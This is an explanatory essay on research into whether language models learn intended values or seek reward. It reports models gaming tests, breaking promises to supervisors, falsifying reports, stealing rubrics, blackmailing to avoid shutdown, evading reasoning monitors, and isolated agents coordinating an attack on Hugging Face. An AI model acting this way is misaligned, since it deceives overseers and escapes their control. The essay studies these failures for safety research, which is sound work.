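Language models also train in stages, and a developer can change an earlier stage on purpose. Usually the developer trains the model on a huge amount of general text and then fine-tunes it on examples of the desired behaviour. Model Spec Midtraining, a method that Chloe Li and colleagues released in May 2026, adds a stage between these two stages. A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. In the added stage, the model trains on invented memos, research reports and blog posts that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

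The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment in which two copies of a model trained on different documents and then received the same fine-tuning on which cheeses to prefer, for instance cream cheese over Brie de Meaux. The first copy's documents attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and the second's attributed them to affordability. After the fine-tuning, the first copy leaned towards pro-American positions on policy questions, and the second preferred accessible products in unrelated areas such as art and fashion.

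The cheese examples fitted both explanations, just as the parcels on the mat fitted all three robots' goals. Li and colleagues found that the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and that mentioning the two together wasn't enough. The link between them therefore seems to have mattered, which is evidence against the idea that the documents simply made the first copy pro-American regardless of what it later learned about cheese.

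The researchers also tested whether the method prevents harmful behaviour. In their scenarios, an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down and can protect itself by harmful means such as blackmail. The table shows the average rate of misaligned behaviour. The comparison method, OpenAI's deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason about its safety rules before it answers.

| Model | Before | With Model Spec Midtraining | With deliberative alignment |
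|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 7% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 5% | 48% |

According to The Decoder, the method also needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data for comparable results. Specs that explained their rules worked better than specs that only listed them. Models given only the rules tended to reinterpret them to justify harm, for example by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent.

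Li and colleagues didn't test whether these effects survive stronger training such as reinforcement learning, and looked at only one kind of misalignment. A later study, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), also casts some doubt on how much the explanations contribute. The researchers gave models documents about a charter, then tested them on clauses that the later fine-tuning had left out. The original documents included many examples of models following those clauses. When the researchers replaced the examples with the same amount of general description, the benefit shrank in both models. Some of the apparent learning from reasons may therefore come from examples seen earlier in training.

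### Correct answers and suspicious reasoning

An even smaller change can affect what a model learns. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, the researchers changed only the instruction that came with the training examples. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming tasks that each included a faulty test that an honest solution would fail. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time.

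The researchers then produced ten attempts at each problem and selected honest ones. They checked these for remaining cheats with another model and by hand, which left 146 examples with honest final answers. They trained one copy of the model on these examples with the original instruction attached, and another copy with the instruction removed.

On new problems of the same kind, the first copy cheated less than before, as one would expect. The second copy cheated more, even though a perfect grader would have given full marks to all of its training examples.

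The model's reasoning before each answer seems to explain the result. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. With the instruction removed, these thoughts no longer looked like a response to the user, so training on the examples taught the model to think this way unprompted. Alex Turner, who advised the researchers, had suggested beforehand that perfect labels might not prevent this, and the result fits his view that reward strengthens whatever processing produced the rewarded answer.

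Some invented numbers show how training on honest answers could increase cheating. Suppose a model can cheat only after it has thought about the tests.

| | Thinks about the tests | Cheats when it does | Cheats overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A before training | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Model A after training | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Model B before training | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Model B after training | 90% | 20% | 18% |

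Both models learn to resist the temptation more often, but model A also learns to think of it five times as often. Training other OpenAI models on the same examples produced a similar split. Cheating increased in GPT-4o and decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. But in every case, removing the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in.

Another possible explanation is that models can sometimes pick up a trait from another model's text through hidden patterns that have no visible connection with the trait. This mostly happens when the two models share the same origin, so the results from the other models suggest that it can't be the full explanation. Readers of the post suggested training on the answers without the reasoning as a more direct test, and the researchers agreed that it would be valuable. One reader wondered whether the checking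 model had missed some cheats. The researchers had found two or three that it missed and removed them. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where nobody needed to judge what counted as cheating.

They don't think this is why leading models cheat today. Ariana Azarbal and colleagues later used this effect to reduce misbehaviour. They produced answers under instructions that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained a model on those answers as if the instructions had allowed misbehaviour. The model learned to resist misbehaving even when it had permission.

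### Permission to cheat

In practice, graders sometimes reward cheating. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of what else a model learns when this happens. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, they used real programming environments from Claude's development and gave a model information about ways to cheat in them. When the model learned to cheat, its scores rose sharply on all the researchers' tests of misalignment, including tests for behaviour nobody had trained it to show.

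Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to a broad one **emergent misalignment**. Jan Betley and colleagues had discovered it earlier in 2025 in models they fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user. Those models also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. But in the original tests, models trained on the same insecure code didn't become broadly misaligned if the user in the training examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class.

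MacDiarmid and colleagues tried something similar with reward, changing the instructions during training to say that cheating was allowed. This technique is called **inoculation prompting**. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%. Strict warnings against cheating increased misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

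Successful cheating could earn the same reward with or without permission, but the model learned different things in the two cases. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the model's original training text links cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission breaks this link. Cheating is also practice in disobedience when it goes against the model's instructions, but not when they allow it.

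*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern. Misalignment increased in runs that learned to cheat but not in the others. When cheating was permitted, models that cheated scored much like models that never had. The researchers also tried to teach the permission in advance by training a model on documents saying that cheating is compatible with good behaviour. The model came to express this belief, even under hostile questioning and in debates, but it still became misaligned.

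This result raises doubts about Model Spec Midtraining, which also relies on documents. Instructions may work differently from documents because an instruction is in the model's context every time it cheats, whereas a belief from earlier documents may play no part in what the model is processing at that moment. That would matter a great deal if Byrnes is right that credit goes to whatever the agent is thinking about.

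Safety training afterwards reduced misalignment less than giving the model permission to cheat during training. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating models ordinary safety training, based on human ratings of conversations. This removed the misalignment on tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted on its own.

### When permission becomes a trigger

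Dubiński and colleagues looked for misalignment that inoculation might have left behind. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the examples from Betley's study in which the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. These models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers put the same questions inside a request about preparing material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. For models trained from GPT-4o in the same way, the figure was 0.3%.

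The contrast was much sharper in another experiment. Fine-tuning without inoculation had led GPT-4.1 to claim to be Adolf Hitler in 31% of answers when asked its name with a certain formatting instruction. The researchers repeated the training with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. This suppressed the effect in nine of ten runs when they tested the model without the added instruction. When they put the instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Some models also claimed to be Hitler after an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters. With an instruction to be funny when roleplaying, the rate ranged from 0% in some runs to 90% in others. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked better, and the behaviour returned only under instructions very similar to it.

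Such experiments differ from Anthropic's in ways that probably make the problem worse. A language model trained by reinforcement learning learns from its own answers and usually writes out its reasoning before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two features separately by fine-tuning models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the prompt included the exact training instruction.

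| Model | Training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | From another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Its own | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | From another model, written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | From another model, with the reasoning deleted | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | From another model, with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

Both features helped, but neither eliminated the problem. Learning from its own answers made little difference to a third model, Qwen3-32B. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested their models without the permission, so we can't infer from their 75–90% reduction how the models would behave if a user happened to write something similar.

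*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to tie the bad behaviour to an invented word that ordinary users would be unlikely to type. The behaviour still appeared without the word. Common English synonyms often triggered it, and so did instructions that the word did *not* apply, though the effect varied widely in strength between runs.

In these cases the model seems to have learned to behave differently in different circumstances, the kind of mixture that Kokotajlo and colleagues thought likely. A developer who tested it only on ordinary questions would conclude that the inoculation had worked. To find the other behavior, she would have to guess which cues trigger it, and Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone could do so without knowing the training data.

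### Small models and constructed data

The maze agents give the clearest results because the experimenters controlled everything, but a network that has seen only small mazes has few goals it could learn. A language model's training is far more varied, which should rule out many unintended goals, just as moving the coin in a few training levels did in CoinRun. But this variety also exposes the model to many more ideas about what its training might be for, and developers can't create training examples that separate the intended goal from every alternative.

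It is less clear whether the language models in these experiments have learned goals at all. An agent that crosses a maze to get a key is pursuing a goal, but a model that gives pro-American answers to policy questions may only have adopted a set of opinions. We would have to watch it carry out long tasks to know whether it pursues them. The shutdown scenarios come closer to such a test because the model can act in them, but they are invented, and the model may be able to tell.

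Researchers also built the ambiguity into most of these experiments. Li and colleagues wrote the documents about cheese so that two explanations would fit, and the perfect-labels study used 146 examples selected for the purpose. The experiments established that the same rewards or examples can lead to different behavior, but not how often this happens in a company's ordinary training. MacDiarmid and colleagues came closest to ordinary training by using real programming tasks and real reinforcement learning, though they had told their model about ways to cheat.

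Much also depends on how long training continues. A reader of the perfect-labels post expected that with enough honest examples the cheating would eventually fall below its original rate. In Brown and Young's mazes, 3 million steps of training towards a new object didn't erase the old preference, but the agent had no reason to drop it, since the two objects never appeared together. For language models, it would be informative to give both of Li's cheese models the same long course of reinforcement learning, on tasks where pro-American and affordable choices sometimes earn different rewards, and see whether their values converge.

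## Experiments on whether language models follow the grader

In the maze and document experiments, researchers changed how an agent learned, then checked which goal it ended up with. They can instead take a language model already trained with reinforcement learning and change what it believes about its grader. If the model wants the grader's approval, its behaviour should change too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this on several models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

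### When approval and the task coincide

If the grader gives a point for working code, a model whose goal is to do what the developer intends and a model whose goal is only to get the point will both write working code. They get the same score, like the parcel robots.

Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels helped because the agent then lost some reward by running to the right. A reward-seeker is harder to correct because it follows the reward wherever the developer moves it, and it loses nothing as long as it predicts the grader correctly.

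But one of the two models does what it believes the developer or user wants, while the other does what it believes the grader rewards, so they should act differently when those beliefs conflict. Højmark and colleagues therefore measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They use "grader" to include the graders of later tests and the monitors that watch a model in use.

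A model may also reason about graders when it writes code but not when it chats, so any measurement applies only to the kind of task the researchers used.

### Why the researchers didn't just tell the model

The obvious way to test whether a model follows the grader is to tell it in its prompt what the grader rewards, and sometimes this works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a model that was supposed to give the user a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

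But a capable model may realise that someone is testing it. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because that was what graders would reward. A tester who saw only its choice would have concluded that it cared more about users than about graders. In another transcript, a model decided that the grader's stated preference was a trap. These transcripts are illustrations that the researchers picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

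A model might also disbelieve the prompt, because the preferences in these experiments are false and rather silly, such as a company's leaders insisting on a particular kind of loop.

Reading the model's reasoning is not a reliable substitute. A model can act on a belief it never writes down, and its written reasoning often doesn't match what it does next.

Højmark and colleagues therefore taught the beliefs by **synthetic document fine-tuning**, which trains a model on invented documents that treat a claim as true. The model learns the claim much as it learned most of what it knows about the world, and the later test doesn't need to mention it.

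### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The measurement goes like this:

1. The researchers pick a choice with no right answer. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop.
2. A language model writes thousands of invented blog posts, news articles and memos in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
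3. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, with no hint about which style anyone prefers.
5. The researchers compare how often the two copies use comprehensions.

The result is a gap:

gap = (rate when the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops) − (rate when the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions)

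The figures in this table are invented, for a model that would normally use comprehensions 70% of the time.

| What the model follows | Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 95% | 20% | +75 points |
| Users | 20% | 95% | −75 points |
| Neither | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The test resembles spoiling a rat's food, but the researchers change the model's belief about the grader instead of the value of a food. They never reward comprehensions or loops afterward, so a model that had learned only a fixed habit of using comprehensions would keep using them.

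The researchers settled on two opposing preferences after some failed attempts. At first they taught each copy what a single party wanted, and the results were much the same whichever party they chose. One model trained to please OpenAI's leaders learned from documents that European Union law favoured comprehensions. It reasoned that the leaders must support the law, and used comprehensions to please them. Similarly, a model that learns what the grader likes may assume that users like it too. It can't easily assume this when the documents describe users as wanting the opposite.

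The researchers also kept descriptions of AI behaviour out of the documents. If the documents had described models adopting comprehensions, a copy could have imitated those models regardless of the grader's preferences.

Besides loops, the tests covered whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let them stop the program. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU regulation, included as one the model had little reason to care about. Each side of a conflict had about 4,600 documents, and the two sides matched in total length.

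When averaging across tasks, the researchers used log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the rate, instead of percentages. Rises from 50% to 54% and from 95% to 99% are both 4 points, but the first raises the odds from 1 to about 1.2 and the second from 19 to 99. With log-odds, a strong preference therefore still shows up in the average when a model was already close to 100%.

### Do beliefs from documents affect behaviour?

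The models in *Shallow Beliefs* became misaligned despite what they had learned from documents, which is a reason to worry about this method.

Højmark and colleagues had a similar problem in early experiments. Their models answered direct questions about the documents correctly but often failed to use the information while programming. This kind of training usually puts a tag at the start of each document and mixes in ordinary text, so that the model doesn't bring up its new beliefs too often. After the researchers removed both precautions, the models used the information more readily, though still not reliably in every task.

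Documents about graders can help produce a model that acts on the information in them. Anthropic built a deliberately misaligned version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B using documents that described 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers in training. Anthropic concluded from the model's behaviour in new situations that the model had internalised the misaligned objective. But the documents were only the first of three stages of training, so this doesn't show that they would have been enough on their own.

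Even a strongly reward-seeking model will show no gap if it doesn't recall the relevant belief during the task. A small gap is therefore weaker evidence against reward-seeking than a large gap is for it.

### Checking the method on known cases

To check the method on models with known goals, the researchers made three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. One was meant to please users, one to please the grader, and one to please OpenAI's leaders.

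They put the model in a workspace whose files contained different parties' conflicting preferences and told it to follow one party. They kept only the attempts in which it did so, then had the model rewrite its reasoning as if it had wanted to please that party all along. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on these attempts with the instruction removed.

On short Python tasks, each model favoured the party it was meant to please in every comparison. The grader-pleasing model favoured the grader over users by 81 points. Across four sets of programming tasks, the models mostly did the same, but the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader over users in three of the four.

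Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the user-pleasing model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the extra training moved it towards users, but apparently not far enough. If so, the method still detected the direction of the change. A single gap seems to be a poor measure of whether a model favours users or the grader, and comparing gaps between two versions of the same model is safer.

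When asked what style EU law preferred, the leadership-pleasing model answered correctly only 27% of the time, although it was trained on as many documents about EU law as about OpenAI's leaders. Training on the EU documents alone raised this to nearly 100%, so the documents weren't the problem. A closer analysis found that in 18% of its answers, the model recalled both preferences correctly, considered what the leaders would want to hear, and gave their preference as the law's. Its goal had affected its answers to factual questions, even though nobody had asked it to please anyone.

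### A grader's growing influence

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so these checkpoints differ from the o3 released to the public.

The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each of the four checkpoints, one for every combination of six pairs of parties, three coding choices and two directions. They tested all 144 copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these sets involved a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a safety report, but they looked only at the style of the code.

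On average, the grader's advantage over every other party grew during the run. The gaps between the other parties, which serve as controls, changed comparatively little. If reinforcement learning had simply made the model more responsive to whatever it read about anyone's preferences, these gaps might have grown as much as the grader's advantage.

| Pair of parties | Probability that the average gap grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest |
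|---|---|
| Grader and users | 1.000 |
| Grader and OpenAI's leaders | 1.000 |
| Grader and EU law | 1.000 |
| Users and OpenAI's leaders | 0.623 |
| Users and EU law | 0.980 |
| OpenAI's leaders and EU law | 0.835 |

These probabilities measure confidence that a gap grew, not how much it grew. A probability of 0.980 means that users probably gained influence relative to EU law as well, but the change was small.

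The results also varied a good deal between tasks. On the short Python tasks, the probability that the gap grew was at least 0.99 for every pair that included the grader. On programming tasks combined with ethical dilemmas, the grader probably declined relative to users, since the probability that it gained was only 0.171. On a set of realistic programming exercises, the results were uncertain for all three grader pairs. Højmark and colleagues don't know why. Those tasks may make the model think less about graders, or the model may be worse at recalling the documents during them.

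The later checkpoints mentioned the documents' claims more often in their reasoning, which might explain the whole trend. When the researchers counted only attempts that recalled the claims correctly, the grader gaps still seemed to grow, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pair. But this filter left at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's attempts on any of the ten tasks with a moral conflict, so the evidence against this explanation is weaker than the probabilities suggest. The trend also remained when the researchers compared attempts with equally long reasoning, and when they used percentages instead of log-odds.

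The trend might also arise because a grader is closer to the subject of programming than a user is. A model that had become better at programming might then recall beliefs about the grader more easily. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they haven't done so. They note that the trend also appeared in tasks less like routine programming.

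### A promise to a supervisor

Because the choice of quotation marks hardly matters, the researchers used the same method to test honesty. They taught one copy of each checkpoint that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty. They taught the other copy the reverse.

In the test, the model could finish a programming task only by using a certain file-editing tool. To get the necessary permissions, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use that tool. The table shows how often it made the promise and then broke it, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

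| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap rose from about 0.7 to 4.2. In another transcript that the researchers chose as an illustration, the late model recalled that the leaders treated any broken commitment as a failure, and considered admitting that it couldn't finish. It then reasoned that the grader would probably run the tests, made the promise and broke it.

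The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents than it had before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general. This would have affected both copies, so the gap between their percentages is more informative than either percentage alone.

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing had little effect on its behavior. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty had a much larger effect. Perhaps the model already assumed that graders reward finished tasks, which it could reasonably have learned from a capabilities run.

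In a second test, the model had to choose between falsifying a regulatory report and accepting bad consequences for being honest. The gap in how often it falsified the report was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

A model can score high on a safety test without valuing honesty, because a reward-seeker will be honest for as long as it expects the test to reward honesty. The late copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty kept its promise in 91% of attempts, and a tester who saw only that copy might have concluded that it valued honesty. The other copy had been through the same reinforcement learning and usually lied.

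These late copies are fairly similar to the agents in the deflationary argument, since they do what they think earns reward. But what they think earns reward matters a great deal to the supervisor, just as it mattered to the customers whether bricks or parcels raised the robots' counters.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum page for *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* expected OpenAI's preferences to win more often after safety training. This remains an open question because Højmark and colleagues didn't apply the method to an o3 model with safety training. The commenter also found it odd for a company's leaders to have a strong policy about quotation marks. That oddness may have weakened the leaders' influence in the style tests, but the concern applies less to honesty, which leaders could plausibly demand.

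### What cheating teaches

A model that cheats on programming tasks may have learned only a trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped. Such a model has no reason to follow a grader's preference for code that uses comprehensions. If a cheating model does follow that preference, it has probably learned something broader about pleasing graders.

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models for this test. It had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on programming tasks that rewarded them whenever the tests passed. Both models had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues ran the comprehension experiment on the versions of each model from before and after this training. The table shows the gap in the grader's favour on short Python tasks.

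| Model | Opponent | Before learning to cheat | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Users | 29 points | 83 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | Average of all three | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | Users | 0 points | 7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | Average of all three | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned the cheats either model had learned, so a collection of tricks does not easily explain the change in gpt-oss-120b. Redwood's separate impression that this model absorbed its training more strongly than Kimi did is consistent with the figures.

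When the researchers asked the cheating gpt-oss-120b simple questions about the documents, it gave no usable answer in 23 of 96 attempts because it treated the question as a task whose answer it should look up. It tried to search a folder of code that didn't exist, or the web, which it couldn't reach. Højmark and colleagues connect this to its training, where it had learned to look for information about the grader.

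They suggest that developers could track the gap during training, since a sudden rise might mean a grader had begun to reward something the developers didn't want. An early warning would be useful because cheating can lead to broader misalignment, as MacDiarmid and colleagues found in a training setup that Golechha, Black and Bloom have since reproduced. Nobody has yet shown that the gap rises early enough to help.

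### Approval as an end or a means

A **terminal** reward-seeker pursues reward or approval for its own sake, while an **instrumental** one pursues it as a means to something else, such as protecting another goal from training.

Højmark and colleagues deliberately don't separate the two kinds. Both would write comprehensions on learning that the grader preferred them, so both would produce the same gap. The late o3 checkpoint could be either kind, or a mixture. It could also have a narrower motive, such as a rule of doing whatever passes tests, learned across thousands of programming tasks.

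An agent's reasons for seeking reward matter most when the grader loses its influence. An instrumental reward-seeker then has no use for approval and can turn to its other goal. A terminal one still wants approval, but it is unclear what it would do if nobody were grading. It might look for another grader to please or, in an extreme case, try to take control of the reward itself.

In principle, a tester could extend the method by teaching one copy of the model that the grader's verdict will change it, and another that the developers will throw the verdict away. In the second case, an instrumental reward-seeker that wanted to avoid being changed should ignore the grader, while a terminal reward-seeker that valued approval should still follow it. But a model that wanted the reward signal itself, rather than anyone's approval, might also ignore a verdict that led to no reward. To interpret the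 result, the tester would need to know which kind of reward the model wanted.

### An attempt to repeat the result with Olmo

The o3 trend comes from a single training run, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because OpenAI hasn't released the checkpoints. Olmo 3 is a thoroughly documented open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check, such as whether the tests pass. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried a similar experiment with Olmo 3 and did not replicate the effect.

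The two results are compatible because the models and their training differ. The o3 run focused on capabilities. Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning and then learned from pairs of better and worse answers before its reinforcement learning. Those stages may have given it habits of serving users that later training didn't remove. The amount of reinforcement learning could matter too, since o3's grader gap was smaller at the early checkpoint.

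Reinforcement learning did affect how Olmo reasoned about tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the model remarked, during safety tests, that someone might be testing it. The rate was about 1% in the first stage of training, rose with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply when the model learned from pairs of answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled it. If vigji's result is right, a model can become more aware of tests without becoming more eager to please whoever grades them.

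But the replication was a small project for ARENA, a training course in AI safety, and small projects can easily miss a real effect. Højmark and colleagues spent a long time adjusting their documents and training before they got reliable results. They warn that when the method finds nothing in a new model, a problem with the setup may be the reason.

A study's **statistical power** is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. To find out whether reinforcement learning widened a gap, a researcher has to estimate four rates, two before the training and two after. If each rate is near 50% and comes from n attempts, the standard error of the change, a measure of its random variation, is about 1/√n:

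- With 100 attempts per rate, it is about 10 points.
- With 1,000 attempts per rate, it is about 3 points.

Learning to cheat widened Kimi's gap between grader and users by only 7 points. An effect of that size would be hard to distinguish from noise with 100 attempts per rate, and just detectable with 1,000, roughly the number Højmark and colleagues used for Kimi. o3's gap in promise-breaking was 16 points at the early checkpoint and 78 at the late one, a difference that would be obvious even in a small study. A null result from a careful study of Olmo could therefore rule out a change as large as o3's, but not one as small as Kimi's.

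More attempts can't remove the variation that comes from fine-tuning itself. When Højmark and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning run five times, using sets of documents that overlapped by more than 80%, the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. The rates would probably have varied more with entirely separate sets of documents.

vigji has published the code, documents and test results, so others can check the setup. The most useful addition would be a version of Olmo trained to please its grader. If the same documents produced a large gap in that model, the lack of one in the ordinary Olmo would be much stronger evidence that its reinforcement learning hadn't made it a reward-seeker.

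## Observations of frontier models in training and use

In the belief experiments, researchers altered the models they tested. Developers and outside evaluators have also recorded how leading models behave without such changes. These observations are closer to ordinary use, but the causes of the behaviour are harder to identify.

### Models that knew they were cheating

In 2025, models from several developers began to get impossibly high scores on tasks set by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that the models exploited bugs in the scoring code or subverted the task instead of solving the problem. The models showed that they knew users wouldn't approve, and they rejected cheating when asked about it, so they hadn't misunderstood what users wanted.

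Such a model's goal might be reward, or only passing the tests. Its rejection of cheating doesn't show which, because it may behave differently when answering questions than when writing programs.

Later cases vary in how much they involve the grader. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by a research institute concerned with AI risk, includes these:

- Cursor, which makes programming software, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of software problems. The reviewer judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution.
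- Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then searched the internet for the answers. It documented two successes and sixteen failures.
- METR found that the same model tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of a test called MirrorCode, including by trying to steal the grading rubric.

A model can look up a known fix without thinking about a grader, as many programmers do, but to steal a rubric it has to represent that something is grading it. But even the rubric is only a means of passing, so none of these cases shows a model pursuing the reward signal itself, which is what Turner's argument was about.

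### Talk of graders during training

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines o3's written reasoning at successive checkpoints, before any safety training. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given, such as hidden tests or monitors.

The share of samples in which the model remarked that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both, so the model wasn't only getting better at spotting safety tests. The rise wasn't simply due to longer reasoning either, since in a scenario about falsifying a log, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

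In another scenario, the model fills in a private survey that will affect what powers it gets later, then has to give a safety board a copy. In one transcript, it considered which answers would maximise its final reward and added that "we only care about grade for this conversation". Taken literally, this describes an agent that wants reward only for the current episode. But the researchers chose the transcript as an illustration, and the model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably.

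The model's reasoning also depended on what was at stake. Its talk of evaluation increased considerably over the run when the researchers told it that a high quiz score would block its deployment, but not when they told it that a low score would. If this talk were only a verbal habit, it should have increased in both versions.

Other developers' models also reason about graders. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI cite the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's published reports on its tests of those models, as evidence that several companies' training checkpoints do this without special prompting.

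Safety training had very different effects on o3 in different scenarios. The table compares the late checkpoint with the released model.

| Scenario | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have finished an impossible programming task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Scoring low on purpose to avoid a bad consequence | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

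Such reasoning seems to be rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal OpenAI conversations with Codex, the company's programming agent, and in about 0.03% of model turns in sampled public ChatGPT traffic. These figures exclude anything the initial filter missed, and the two rates aren't comparable because they come from different models.

### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

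The fall in log falsification may mean that the model has learned to be honest for its own sake, or that it still reasons about the grader without writing this down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which.

Reasoning can also change while behaviour stays the same. In the survey scenario, the model thought more and more about oversight and reward during training, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning. If thoughts about the grader caused its later misbehaviour, something else must have caused similar behaviour earlier. Alternatively, the model might have mentioned the grader to justify what it was going to do anyway.

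*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar ambiguity. Researchers warned a late training checkpoint that a human would review its response, but it still gamed the task in some attempts. In these cases, it often reasoned that the warning was a bluff, for instance because there was too much data for anyone to check. It may have actually estimated the risk and found it small, or it may have already been inclined to game the task and needed a reason to ignore the warning.

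But a model's written reasoning can affect what it does. Schoen and colleagues found earlier that o3's remarks that it was probably in an alignment test changed how often it misbehaved.

Even finding the relevant passages is difficult. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight outside the scenario. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this, and a search for "grader" would have missed these words.

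This problem may be getting worse. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls for ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the next version's card, which reports more signs that the model knows when it is being evaluated, and better evasion of reasoning monitors in some tests.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI to read the agents' messages and reasoning.

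Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be done. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into the program. They then looked for ways to make the flag seem honestly earned, because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check how they got it. An agent that wanted only to submit the right flag could have stopped once it knew how to produce it, and one that wanted to do what its developers intended could have reported that its task was impossible.

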